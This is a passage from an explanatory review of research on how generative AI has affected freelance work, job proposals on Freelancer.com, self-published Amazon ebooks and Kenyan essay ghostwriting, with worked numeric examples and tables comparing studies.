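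The snapshot leaves out anyone who closed their account before March 2026, so it may understate the losses of weak freelancers, as Hui and colleagues' data may have done. The sample includes only people who worked in 2022, so it also leaves out everyone who joined later. If clients moved to cheap newcomers, the study would record the contracts that established freelancers lost but not the ones newcomers gained, so it may understate the shift towards cheaper workers. UCLA Anderson Review says that more work is going to less experienced freelancers who use AI to improve their work, but the study has no newcomers and no data on who uses AI.

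The data also don't show which client made which choice. Siddiq and Zhang concede that individual clients may have changed their minds, or that different clients may now be hiring. Companies that used to pay for excellent translators, for example, might have switched to AI, leaving the platform to clients who always chose on price. Strong translators would lose work either way, but if only the mix of clients changed, no client would have started treating translators as interchangeable.

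The main estimates fit one straight line to all trades together, from translation and online research to photography and audio production, and writers are only a small part of the data. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so writers may well have lost more work than the straight line implies. Hui and colleagues' early results are still the more direct evidence on whether strong writers lost more than weak ones.

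### Contracts and hourly rates

If the narrowing is real, it is in the demand premium. Siddiq and Zhang didn't test whether skilled freelancers in exposed fields now charge less than before. They had hourly rates for the 39 percent of contracts that paid by the hour, but used them only to check the 2026 snapshot. They found that the people who ask for the most in 2026 had also earned more per hour throughout. This makes a general collapse in the skill premium unlikely, but the check doesn't separate exposed fields from the others.

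Counting contracts doesn't measure income, because a small contract counts the same as a large one. Upwork reported in July 2026 that freelancers started 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier but earned 13 percent less per contract. In translation or copywriting, freelancers could have started fewer contracts and earned more from each.

*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* (2026), by Yiu and colleagues, finds that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in fields more exposed to AI moved away from their previous work and bid for higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to do either, which Yiu and colleagues attribute to their having more to lose by leaving a field they had specialized in. They were also less likely to cut back their activity on the platform. This suggests that they mostly kept competing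 for the work AI had hit hardest, which may be one reason they lost more contracts than others did.

Theory suggests that rates should eventually fall. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, argue that simpler jobs are easier to fill, so workers lose bargaining power and wages can drop even as productivity rises. Siddiq and Zhang expect that price competition could force freelancers to charge less in the long run. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* finds no change in what freelancers bid or what clients paid them on Freelancer.com in the months after the AI cover-letter tool arrived in 2023.

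## Job applications on Freelancer.com: when good prose stops showing ability

Programmers and consultants write to get work, even though they don't sell prose. Siddiq and Zhang found that on Upwork, education, work history and the rest of a profile predicted fewer contracts in AI-exposed trades after ChatGPT came out than before. Job applications are even more exposed, because applicants write a new one for each job and a language model can now do the writing. So a programmer who has never been paid to write can still lose work because prose has become cheap.

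### Why a costly letter is worth reading

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about applicants from things that have little to do with the job, using education as his main example. Employers can't see who is able, but if able people find a degree easier to get, only they will bother, and employers can safely pay graduates more even if the degree taught them nothing useful. The degree works as a signal only because able people can get it more easily. It wouldn't separate them from the rest if it were equally hard for everyone or took no effort.

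Cover letters can work the same way. In a made-up market, half the programmers do work worth $150 to a client and half do work worth $100. Clients compete until they pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a letter that shows real understanding of the job takes the better programmers $10 worth of time and the weaker ones $60 worth. The letter raises a programmer's pay by $50, so only the better ones write it. Once a chatbot can write such letters for free, everyone sends one, and clients who can't tell the programmers apart pay them all the average, $125.

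| | Better programmer keeps | Weaker programmer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Letters take time | $150 − $10 = $140 | $100 |
| Letters are free | $125 | $125 |

The better programmer loses $15 and the weaker one gains $25, while clients still get what they pay for on average. As a group, the programmers are better off because they no longer spend time on letters. But this result depends on everyone having work. If there are more applicants than jobs, clients who can't tell them apart will also hire some weaker programmers over better ones.

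### What clients paid for a tailored proposal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether applications on Freelancer.com worked this way. Freelancers on the site apply for each job with a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Clients were buying code, so the writing mattered only for what they could learn from it about the freelancer.

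Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, grade the proposals on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood its goal, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but a near-copy of another proposal by the same person got no marks for tailoring. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other.

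Before ChatGPT, freelancers took an average of a minute and a half to read a post and apply. Even so, scoring one standard deviation higher on the proposal (about 3 points) improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Clients showed a significant willingness to pay for the tailoring marks but not for the general marks, so correct English and a professional tone alone did little to win programmers work on the site.

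Clients had good reason to value tailored proposals. The same freelancer wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the four months from late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
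| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one extra point | about $9 | about $3 |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish, per point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The value of a point fell more than the value of a standard deviation because scores had become more spread out. Because only some applicants used AI, proposals didn't all come to look the same. Clients could still see which ones were well tailored, but good tailoring no longer showed who had made an effort. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool had an average score of 11.9, and the ones among them that took longer scored lower. Clients weren't put off by the AI text itself. At the same score and price, using the tool helped an applicant about as much as cutting the bid by $23, though only paying members had the tool and they may have been better freelancers.

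The timing suggests that AI caused the change. Three extra points used to raise an applicant's chance of winning by 30 to 40 percent. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release, and it fell to about 10 percent after Freelancer.com launched its tool in April 2023. But this before-and-after comparison has no unaffected group, and the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, so clients may have read each one less carefully. Less careful reading wouldn't explain why good proposals stopped predicting good work. The later figure on five-star finishes comes from only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out a link even a third as strong as the old one.

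### Working out ability from minutes

This evidence doesn't show who lost work, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT to estimate it. Each freelancer chooses a bid and how long to spend on the proposal. Spending more time raises the proposal's score on average, but luck also affects it. The client then weighs the price, the freelancer's visible record and the ability that the score suggests.

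The model estimates ability from the time freelancers spend on their proposals, because nobody can observe ability directly. Spending *e* minutes on a proposal costs a freelancer *e*² ÷ 2*A* dollars, where *A* is larger for abler people. In an example with invented numbers, each extra minute adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a job that would bring $100 in profit, so a minute is worth $1. An extra minute costs about *e* ÷ *A* dollars, so a freelancer with an *A* of 1 stops after one minute and a freelancer with an *A* of 3 stops after three. Anyone who spends three minutes must therefore have an *A* of 3.

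The bids show what it costs each freelancer to do the job, including the other work they give up. A freelancer who bids low when a higher bid would hardly have reduced their chance of being hired must have a low cost.

On these estimates, clients would pay $52 more for a freelancer whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Proposal scores were a fairly good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. Reputation, country and speed of applying explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, with a correlation of 0.19, perhaps because they had better-paid work elsewhere.

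"Ability" here means only whatever makes a person willing to put time into a proposal, so a brilliant programmer who hates writing proposals would count as less able. The model accounts separately for skill that shows up in a freelancer's reviews. Clients would pay about $87 more for someone in the top reputation group than for a newcomer with a similar proposal. So the finding that reputation barely predicts ability partly follows from the definition.

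The model also treats every application as a one-off, so it estimates negative costs for more than a quarter of freelancers, as if they would pay to do the job. They were probably bidding low to collect reviews.

### The market without written signals

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without proposals. Freelancers could choose only a bid, and clients could judge them only by price and visible record. In the table, surplus means what each side gains from a hire. A freelancer's surplus is pay minus the cost of doing the job and writing proposals, and a client's is the value of the work minus the price.

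| | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% more often |
| Average winning bid | −5% (from $108.02 to $102.68) |
| Freelancers' surplus | −4% |
| Clients' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Able freelancers lost work, especially those whose high costs kept them from bidding low. Clients hired the ablest freelancers with the highest costs 24 percent less often, and equally able ones with the lowest costs 15 percent less often. The least able freelancers gained work. Clients got weaker programmers but paid them less, which left the clients roughly as well off as before. In the terms used for Upwork, the demand premium of the ablest fifth over the least able fifth shrank by about 29 percent.

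Freelancers as a group were worse off in the simulation, even though they no longer spent any time on proposals. That saving left programmers better off in the made-up market with two kinds of programmer. But in the simulation each job has many applicants, and they compete harder on price without proposals to set them apart.

The simulation removes the signal entirely and holds fixed everything else AI did, such as speeding up programmers or changing which jobs clients post. The 19 percent is therefore an estimate of what losing the signal completely would do on its own. In 2024 clients still gave some weight to a better proposal, so the actual loss of the signal had probably shifted hiring by less than 19 percent.

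The actual average winning bid fell 4.6 percent, from $113.24 before ChatGPT to $107.98 afterwards, which is close to the simulated drop. But AI coding tools and the extra applicants could also have pushed prices down, so the match may be luck.

Freelancers don't seem to have saved writing time overall. They spent an average of 1.08 minutes on an application in 2024, down from 1.47, but more than twice as many applied for each job. Multiplying the averages gives about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and about 68 minutes after it. Each application was also 55 percent less likely to win. The simulation probably overstates how well freelancers fare on this point.

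### A button that writes the letter

*Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Cui, Dias and Ye, examines the launch of Freelancer.com's AI tool, using 5.8 million proposals from the three months before it and the five months after. Only some membership plans included the tool, so the researchers could compare freelancers with and without access before and after the launch. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post. This is a cruder test than having a language model judge the tailoring, because an applicant can score well just by repeating the post.

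Using the tool made freelancers' proposals 1.31 standard deviations better tailored than they otherwise would have been. Access to the tool also raised the chance of a callback (a private chat with the client) by 5.2 percent, but that result didn't hold up in further checks.

The tool substituted for writing ability. People who had written well-tailored proposals before the launch gained less from it than those who had sent generic ones. In an earlier draft of the paper, freelancers one standard deviation better than average at tailoring gained between a quarter and a third less. The gap in writing quality narrowed, as it did in the experiments on press releases and emails, but here the people whose writing improved most were trying to sell something other than writing.

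After the AI writing tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers became negative. Freelancers used the tool for only about 17 percent of proposals, yet tailoring also counted for less in the rest. Clients couldn't see who had used the tool, so they gave less weight to tailoring in every proposal. Freelancers who still wrote their own proposals therefore benefited less from tailoring them because others used AI. The drop was larger among clients who had recently hired in the same field, perhaps because they knew what proposals used to look like.

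Clients' greater reliance on reputation favours established freelancers. A newcomer could once make up for a lack of reviews with a thoughtful proposal, but that became harder. It is uncertain how much harder, because the estimated rise in the link between reputation and callbacks is 22 percent, but was about 5 percent in the earlier draft, which used a different measure.

Like bids and pay, the number of jobs filled and completed didn't change after the launch. The steady pay doesn't necessarily contradict the simulated 5 percent fall in wages, because the simulation shows a market that has fully adjusted to having no written signals, while the rollout data cover only five months in which proposals still had some value. Neither study measured the ability of the people clients hired after AI arrived, so the predicted shift towards weaker freelancers remains untested.

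Good writers may have kept a small advantage in how they used the tool. Freelancers submitted most AI drafts with little or no editing (in the earlier draft of the paper, three quarters within a minute of the click), but those who had written better proposals before the launch spent longer revising them. When the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer editing, the offer rate was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average offer rate of about 0.44 percent. But people probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the increase.

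### When AI makes experts easier to spot

AI makes experts easier to identify from their applications if it improves their writing more than other people's, and harder if it improves it less. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. If an expert's pitch rates 7 and a novice's rates 5, an AI that adds 1 point for the expert and 2 for the novice halves the gap, while one that adds 3 for the expert and 1 for the novice doubles it.

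In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote pitches and 801 judged them, all recruited through Prolific. Some writers applied for jobs in data science and management consulting, and others pitched business ideas in retail and education. Each writer had experience in only one of their two fields but wrote for both, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite. The judges, who had experience of hiring or investing in the field, knew which pitches ChatGPT could have shaped and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

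Judges rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher and found them more alike. On average, they put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45 percent with or without ChatGPT (the true figure was about 50). But they found it harder to tell which writers were the experts with ChatGPT, and Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4 to 9 percent.

That range depends on how the errors are measured. The 4 percent figure measures how unsure the judges were, and the 9 percent figure uses the logarithm of their squared errors, which exaggerates changes among small errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose by only about 1 percent, which could easily be chance. With ChatGPT, judges mostly became more cautious. They were confidently right 19 percent of the time, down from 22, and confidently wrong 16 percent of the time, down from 17.

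The pitches were a poor guide to expertise even without ChatGPT. The judges' average squared error was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. So this experiment is better evidence that people can learn little about a stranger from a pitch than that AI destroyed a useful signal. Proposals on Freelancer.com, where a real client was choosing someone for a particular job, had been far more informative.

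Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and the judges' errors rose by about 19 percent on the logarithmic measure. Among writers from other countries, such as Poland, Mexico and South Korea, it helped experts more, and errors fell by about 16 percent. Cowgill and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that among people with limited English, experts still know the vocabulary of their trade and can use it to steer ChatGPT, while novices can't. If they are right, a skilled programmer or consultant who writes poor English may now find it easier to prove their skill.

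Judges also said they would pay 6 to 9 percent more, in hypothetical money, to check a ChatGPT-assisted pitch in some other way, such as a background check on an applicant. This came to a little over $2 a pitch. In a follow-up survey, for hiring, people most often preferred interviews, which take the applicant's time as well as the employer's.

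## Self-published books on Amazon

Novelists who publish their own ebooks have no client to persuade. They upload a file to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, and earn money when a reader buys or borrows the book. Cheap prose can still hurt them because new titles divide readers' spending among more books, an effect called dilution. Amazon sells about two thirds of the world's ebooks, so any dilution should be visible there.

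### Three times as many books

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) counts the new English-language ebooks that Amazon listed each month. Amazon listed about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel and threefold in romance, but by only 30 percent in literature and fiction.

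Researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It detected almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The share of new books with detected AI text rose to 30 percent during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and passed 60 percent during 2025. These shares fit the release figures. If every release above the 2022 level were an AI book, AI books would have made up about two thirds of all releases by late 2025.

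Amazon doesn't publish sales figures for individual books, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings to measure how many people read each one, adjusting for how long it had been on sale. AI books received 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower, 4.22 compared with 4.46.

Much of that gap arises because newcomers and authors whose earlier books had found few readers were more likely to use AI. In eight smaller categories where Reimers and Waldfogel could follow individual authors, AI books from 2023 had 89 percent fewer ratings than other books, but about 35 percent fewer than other books by the same author. More than 40 percent of the books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by established authors.

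Even so, an author's AI books did worse than the same author's other books, whereas AI raised weaker writers' grades in the trials on press releases and emails. This may be because a novel is much longer than an email, or because authors who use AI to write faster spend less time on each book. The penalty for AI books shrank between 2023 and 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this to better models, because authors who had already published several AI books did not do clearly better with the next one.

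From 2024 onwards, authors who had published before ChatGPT's launch released more books. In the latest version of the paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), the number of books they wrote without AI held steady, so the extra books contained AI text. By contrast, other researchers have found that human creators of stock images and anime-style art produced less once AI images arrived.

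### How weaker books can help readers

Nobody knows in advance which books readers will like, so publishing many more books can add some good ones even if most are weak. *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors about the study, compares this to taking more shots on goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novels come out in a month and 100 of them are good. AI then adds 2,000 more, of which 50 are good. The share of good novels falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, so the average novel is worse, but readers have 150 good novels to choose from instead of 100. However, a reader picking at random would have to try about 20 novels to find a good one, instead of 10.

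Reimers and Waldfogel ranked each month's releases in each category by number of ratings. Where releases had grown fastest, the 200 most popular books were no more widely read than before, but lower-ranked books were more widely read. AI has therefore increased readership for books in the middle of the market but not for those at the top.

Those middling books earn their authors very little. In the first version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the book ranked 100th in its category and month typically sells 686 copies in five years, and the book ranked 1,000th sells 57. These figures include some loans to subscribers.

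### An estimate that kept shrinking

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much consumer surplus readers gained from the extra books. Their estimate fell sharply in the course of 2026.

| Version | Estimated gain to readers |
|---|---|
| First version, January | 21% from the actual increase in books, 24% if output doubled, 53% if it tripled |
| Summary by NBER, 1 May | 5% from the actual increase, 10% if output tripled |
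| Revised version, May | 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024, 7.2% in 2025 |
| Latest abstract | "only modestly" |

All the estimates come from a model in which each reader picks the book they like best or does something else. Similar books compete mainly with each other, so each extra title benefits readers less than the one before. With the baseline settings, doubling the number of equally good books makes readers a little less than 50 percent better off.

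In January, Reimers and Waldfogel compared two hypothetical markets with the same number of books. One contained only books like those released from 2020 to 2022, and the other only books like those released from 2023 to 2025. Readers were 13 percent worse off in the second market because the average book was weaker, but the growth in the number of books more than made up for this loss. The gain of "a quarter to a half" in the abstract came from assuming that output would settle at two or three times its old level.

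That method overstated how much readers gained from AI. It tripled the number of books by drawing extra titles at random from everything released between 2023 and 2025, including the many good books written without AI, as if AI had multiplied those authors' output as well. By May, Reimers and Waldfogel had AI-detection results for a large sample, so they could remove the AI books from each year's releases and calculate how much readers would lose. The loss was much smaller than the earlier method implied, because the AI books were weaker than the rest.

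The figures in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) come from in between. They include the same 13 percent loss from weaker books but a much smaller gain from having more books, and NBER doesn't explain the change.

The 7 percent figure falls to 3.2 percent if readers see books as close substitutes and rises to 9.8 percent if they don't. It also leaves out the time readers spend avoiding bad books. A post on the economics blog Conversable Economist accepts a modest gain, provided that people can easily ignore the weak books.

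The same model implies that AI books took readers from human authors. Working backwards from the 7 percent gives AI titles roughly 12 percent of the reading of 2025's new books. About half of that was extra reading, and the other half replaced reading of books written without AI, which would otherwise have had about 6 percent more readers. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how people choose books, because nobody observed readers switching.

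### Sales of genre fiction

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, measured sales directly. Three of the four researchers had also run the contest between AI and writers from MFA programmes. One of the five largest publishers gave the team daily sales data for about 500,000 ebooks on Amazon. They randomly sampled self-published genre fiction, such as romances, thrillers and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, which hardly sell. That left 14,419 books, whose sales they followed until the end of June 2026.

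They ran the full text of every book through Pangram, chapter by chapter. The table covers each book's advance orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale.

| Share of the text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI earned about half as much, on average, as books with no AI text. But their share of all sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. By then, books with at least some AI text held about 40 percent of the top 25 places in the researchers' genre rankings.

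The abstract emphasizes a different comparison, which Rogelberg (2026) repeated for Fortune in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This is weak evidence of dilution because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Novels usually sell best when they are new, and every book in the sample was new in the first quarter, while most were old by the thirteenth.

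In an invented example, 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $90 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one. By the 13th quarter, there are 13 times as many books on sale but only 2.3 times as much quarterly revenue. Quarterly revenue per book has fallen from $90 to about $16, although each new novel still earns $90 in its first quarter.

Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing what new books earned in the same early period after release. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so weak AI books lowering the average don't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue per book with no detected AI text rose by 35 percent. AI had reached that genre latest and least.

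### Why it is only a correlation

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associational. They compared books from different years and genres, and much besides AI differs between them. Readers may have spent less on ebooks in 2025, or moved to audiobooks. The researchers reply that a general slump would have affected fantasy too. But this argument relies heavily on one genre, and fantasy might have been in fashion.

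The timing also fits poorly with dilution as the main cause. Revenue per book rose from 2023 to 2024 for books with and without AI text, although the number of AI books was already growing.

Some other explanations look less likely. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books hardly changed, which is evidence against an influx of human beginners with no following lowering the average for books without AI text. They also found that it was mostly less successful authors who took up AI. This should have raised the average of the "no AI" group, whereas losing successful authors to AI would have lowered it.

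### How the two studies can disagree

Two studies' findings about human authors seem hard to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that books without AI attracted about as many ratings in 2025 as before, and that established authors released more books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI earned less.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | All English-language ebooks, fiction and nonfiction | Self-published genre fiction with some sales |
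| Release dates | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text checked for AI | 1,000-word preview | Whole book |
| Measure of success | Customer ratings | Copies sold, multiplied by price |

An author can publish more books and still earn less from each, so release counts can't show how authors' earnings have changed. Someone who goes from two novels a year that earn $5,000 each to three that earn $3,500 each raises their output by half but their income by only 5 percent. Authors may even publish more because each book earns less.

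Revenue can also fall without a fall in ratings. If an author cuts the price of a novel from $4.99 to $2.99 to compete, the same number of people may read and rate it while it earns 40 percent less. Reimers and Waldfogel collected their ratings in early 2026, so they had only a few months of data for recent books. They used the pattern of ratings for older books to project how many ratings each book would have six years after release. If readers now lose interest in new books sooner, those projections would be too high.

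An average across 30 categories could also hide dilution in genre fiction. Genre readers buy many similar books, so one romance can easily replace another, whereas a surge in AI travel guides does not affect the sales of a biography. The selection of books also explains why the two studies found such different shares of AI. Reimers and Waldfogel included books that nobody buys, and about 40 percent of their sample had no sales rank on the day they checked. Many of the AI books that make up over half of 2025's releases would not have qualified for the other study.

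Both studies use the same detector, Pangram, so its errors affect both. Reimers and Waldfogel's AI share would be too low if some authors wrote the opening by hand and had AI write the rest, because a preview shows only the opening. Checking whole books can make the share too high, because one wrongly flagged passage removes a book from the "no AI" group. Pangram wrongly flags 0.04 percent of human texts in its developers' tests. If that rate applied to each of 250 passages in a novel, about one human-written novel in ten would have at least one false flag. Some of the 17 percent of books with "light" AI text may therefore contain none, though a false flag would hardly ever push a book past 25 percent.

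AI text that Pangram misses would matter more, because the argument that dilution hurts human authors depends on the "no AI" books being written by humans. If authors have learned to disguise AI text, some of the fall in that group's revenue could come from weak AI books.

### Dilution as a legal argument

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and AI companies say that training models on books qualifies. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. A chatbot rarely harms an author by reproducing a particular novel, so authors argue instead that models trained on their books dilute the market by filling it with competing ones. The US Copyright Office has endorsed this theory.

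It got its most important hearing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that a group of authors brought over the training of Meta's models. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that dilution could decide such cases, but ruled for Meta because the authors had presented no evidence of it. He wanted to know whether AI books compete with human ones, how much they reduce sales, and whether the effect would grow. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, wrote their paper partly as an answer. (Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which a judge approved in July 2026, concerned pirated copies and not dilution.)

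Plaintiffs' strongest evidence is that AI-written and human-written books compete, since both appear in the same rankings and readers can't easily tell them apart. Their evidence of lost sales is a correlation, and a defendant could cite Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that human authors write as much as ever and readers are slightly better off.

Authors also have to connect the lost sales to the copying. Competition alone doesn't infringe copyright. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that liability would come from the copying that made the competing books possible. Sales records don't show which model wrote a novel, or whether a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could have written one that sold as well.

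The researchers have some indirect evidence on this. They looked for phrases of five words or more that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One such phrase describes puffing out one's cheeks "like a demented chipmunk". These phrases covered 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 37.7 percent in the 50 top-earning books without AI, and 19.1 percent in literary award winners and nominees. Among the top 200 AI books, the ones with more of these phrases also earned more. But this measures overlap with existing books and doesn't prove that a model copied any of them. The human bestsellers also overlap far more than the award winners do, so much of the overlap may be typical of commercial fiction.

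### Who pays

Human authors of genre fiction are the most likely to lose, especially those who depend on Kindle Unlimited. Subscribers pay about $12 a month to borrow as many books as they like, and Amazon pays authors by the page from a shared fund. Caron (2026) reports in *Kindle+ for Authors* that Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026 and now pays for audiobook listening from the same fund.

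Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fund is $1,000 and subscribers read 100,000 pages. An author whose novels account for 10,000 of them gets $100. If subscribers then read another 25,000 pages, all in AI novels, and Amazon doesn't add to the fund, the author gets $80 without losing any readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues couldn't measure this loss because they valued every copy at its retail price, whether the reader bought it or borrowed it. They found that human books' lead over AI books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where Kindle Unlimited was most common.

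New authors who write their own books struggle to get noticed. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Fortune that a little-known author's novel might not appear among Amazon's related titles, because so many AI books match the same search terms. The romance novelist Coral Hart said that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month, according to a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Few people can write a novel a month unaided. Hart reportedly published more than 200 in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 each.

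A few author names earn a lot from books with substantial AI text. The highest earner in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data made $1.7 million in a year from eight such books, before Amazon's cut. Of the 385 author names that published more such books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output.

Suspicion of AI use also harms some human authors. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the US release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, over allegations that she had used AI, which she denied. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has denied a similar accusation and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove that she wrote her novel herself. Authors now have a reason to take the time to keep such evidence.

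Readers have to sort through the books themselves. Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI generated a book's text, but not when AI only assisted, and it doesn't pass the information on to customers. Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, compared archived copies of the rule in *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) and found the same wording since September 2023. None of the 14,419 books in the genre fiction study carried a disclosure. Star ratings help a little, but only after other people have read the book.

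In September 2023 Amazon capped uploads at three titles a day, and in September 2026 it cut the limit to two a week in each format, such as ebook or paperback (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, Alliance of Independent Authors). The maximum number of new ebooks a self-publisher can upload fell from about 1,100 a year to 104.

The new cap will affect only the most prolific authors, whose books hardly sell. In the eight categories that Reimers and Waldfogel covered completely, the tenth most prolific author of 2025 released just over 100 books, close to what the cap allows. One author's 456 titles had received 37 ratings in total. Under the cap, the author who made $1.7 million from eight books could still have uploaded them all in a month.

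## Freelance writers in Kenya, Bangladesh and Russia

Self-published novelists lose money when readers spread their spending over more books. Freelancers in Nairobi or Dhaka, by contrast, depend on clients in richer countries who hire them because they charge less than writers there.

AI could make clients more or less likely to hire writers abroad. It fixes the grammar and phrasing of people who write English as a second language, which removes a reason to turn them down. But it also writes for the client directly, so the client has no reason to look for cheap labour abroad.

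Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client in Chicago values each point of quality in an article at $20. An American writer charges $90 for an 8-point article. A Bangladeshi writer who knows the subject but has shaky English charges $40 for a 5-point one. With AI, the American's article improves to 8.5 points and the Bangladeshi's to 7. AI alone can write a 6.5-point article for free. The table shows the client's gain from each option, which is the value of the article minus the fee.

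| | American writer | Bangladeshi writer | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $70 | $60 | – |
| Only the writers use AI | $80 | $100 | – |
| The client uses AI too | $80 | $100 | $130 |

The client hires the American in the first row, the Bangladeshi in the second and nobody in the third. The Bangladeshi would have to charge less than $10 to win the job back, because their article is only half a point better than the free one. The American would have to charge less than $40.

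The situation in the middle row may hardly have occurred, since ChatGPT became available to writers and clients on the same day. It could last only where clients can't use AI text without editing, as was the case with student essays, at least for a while.

### Kenya's essay ghostwriters

Students in London or New York who buy essays online often get ones written in Kenya, which they hand in as their own. The BBC interviewed Kennedy, a former teacher who had lived off ghostwriting for five years and had a team of writers. The Guardian reports that Nairobi has an estimated 40,000 ghostwriters, and that others work in India, Pakistan and the UK. Kenya has many graduates who write good English and can't find a formal job.

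*Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?*, a 2023 Context article that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo republished, puts the writers' earnings at between 4,000 and 2 million Kenyan shillings a month ($29 to $14,524). The top of that range is 500 times the bottom, but the gap is a poor measure of the skill premium because earnings also depend on the time of year and how much work a writer takes on. At a hypothetical $10 a page, earning $14,524 would mean delivering about 48 pages a day. Anyone at the top of the range probably runs a team like Kennedy's and keeps a share of what the others earn.

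Four months after ChatGPT's launch, freelance academic writers in Kenya were reporting less work and lower earnings, according to The Standard's *Kenya's academic writing industry threatened as students opt for AI*. Xinrong Zhu's article for Imperial College London also says that demand for Kenyan ghostwriters and their pay plummeted within a few months. That isn't independent confirmation, because Zhu's own data came from a general freelance marketplace and the article seems to rely on press reports about Kenya. A handful of interviews can establish that some writers lost a lot of income, but not how much the whole trade lost.

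Some of the work came back. Langat, a ghostwriter, told Context that his income dropped at the start of 2023 because everyone rushed to try the AI tools, and that the market picked up once lecturers began to recognise AI text. Harold, a student at a university in Wisconsin, tried ChatGPT, had an essay sent back, and returned to the two Kenyan writers he had used before. Students like him were willing to pay for human essays because teachers were less likely to flag them.

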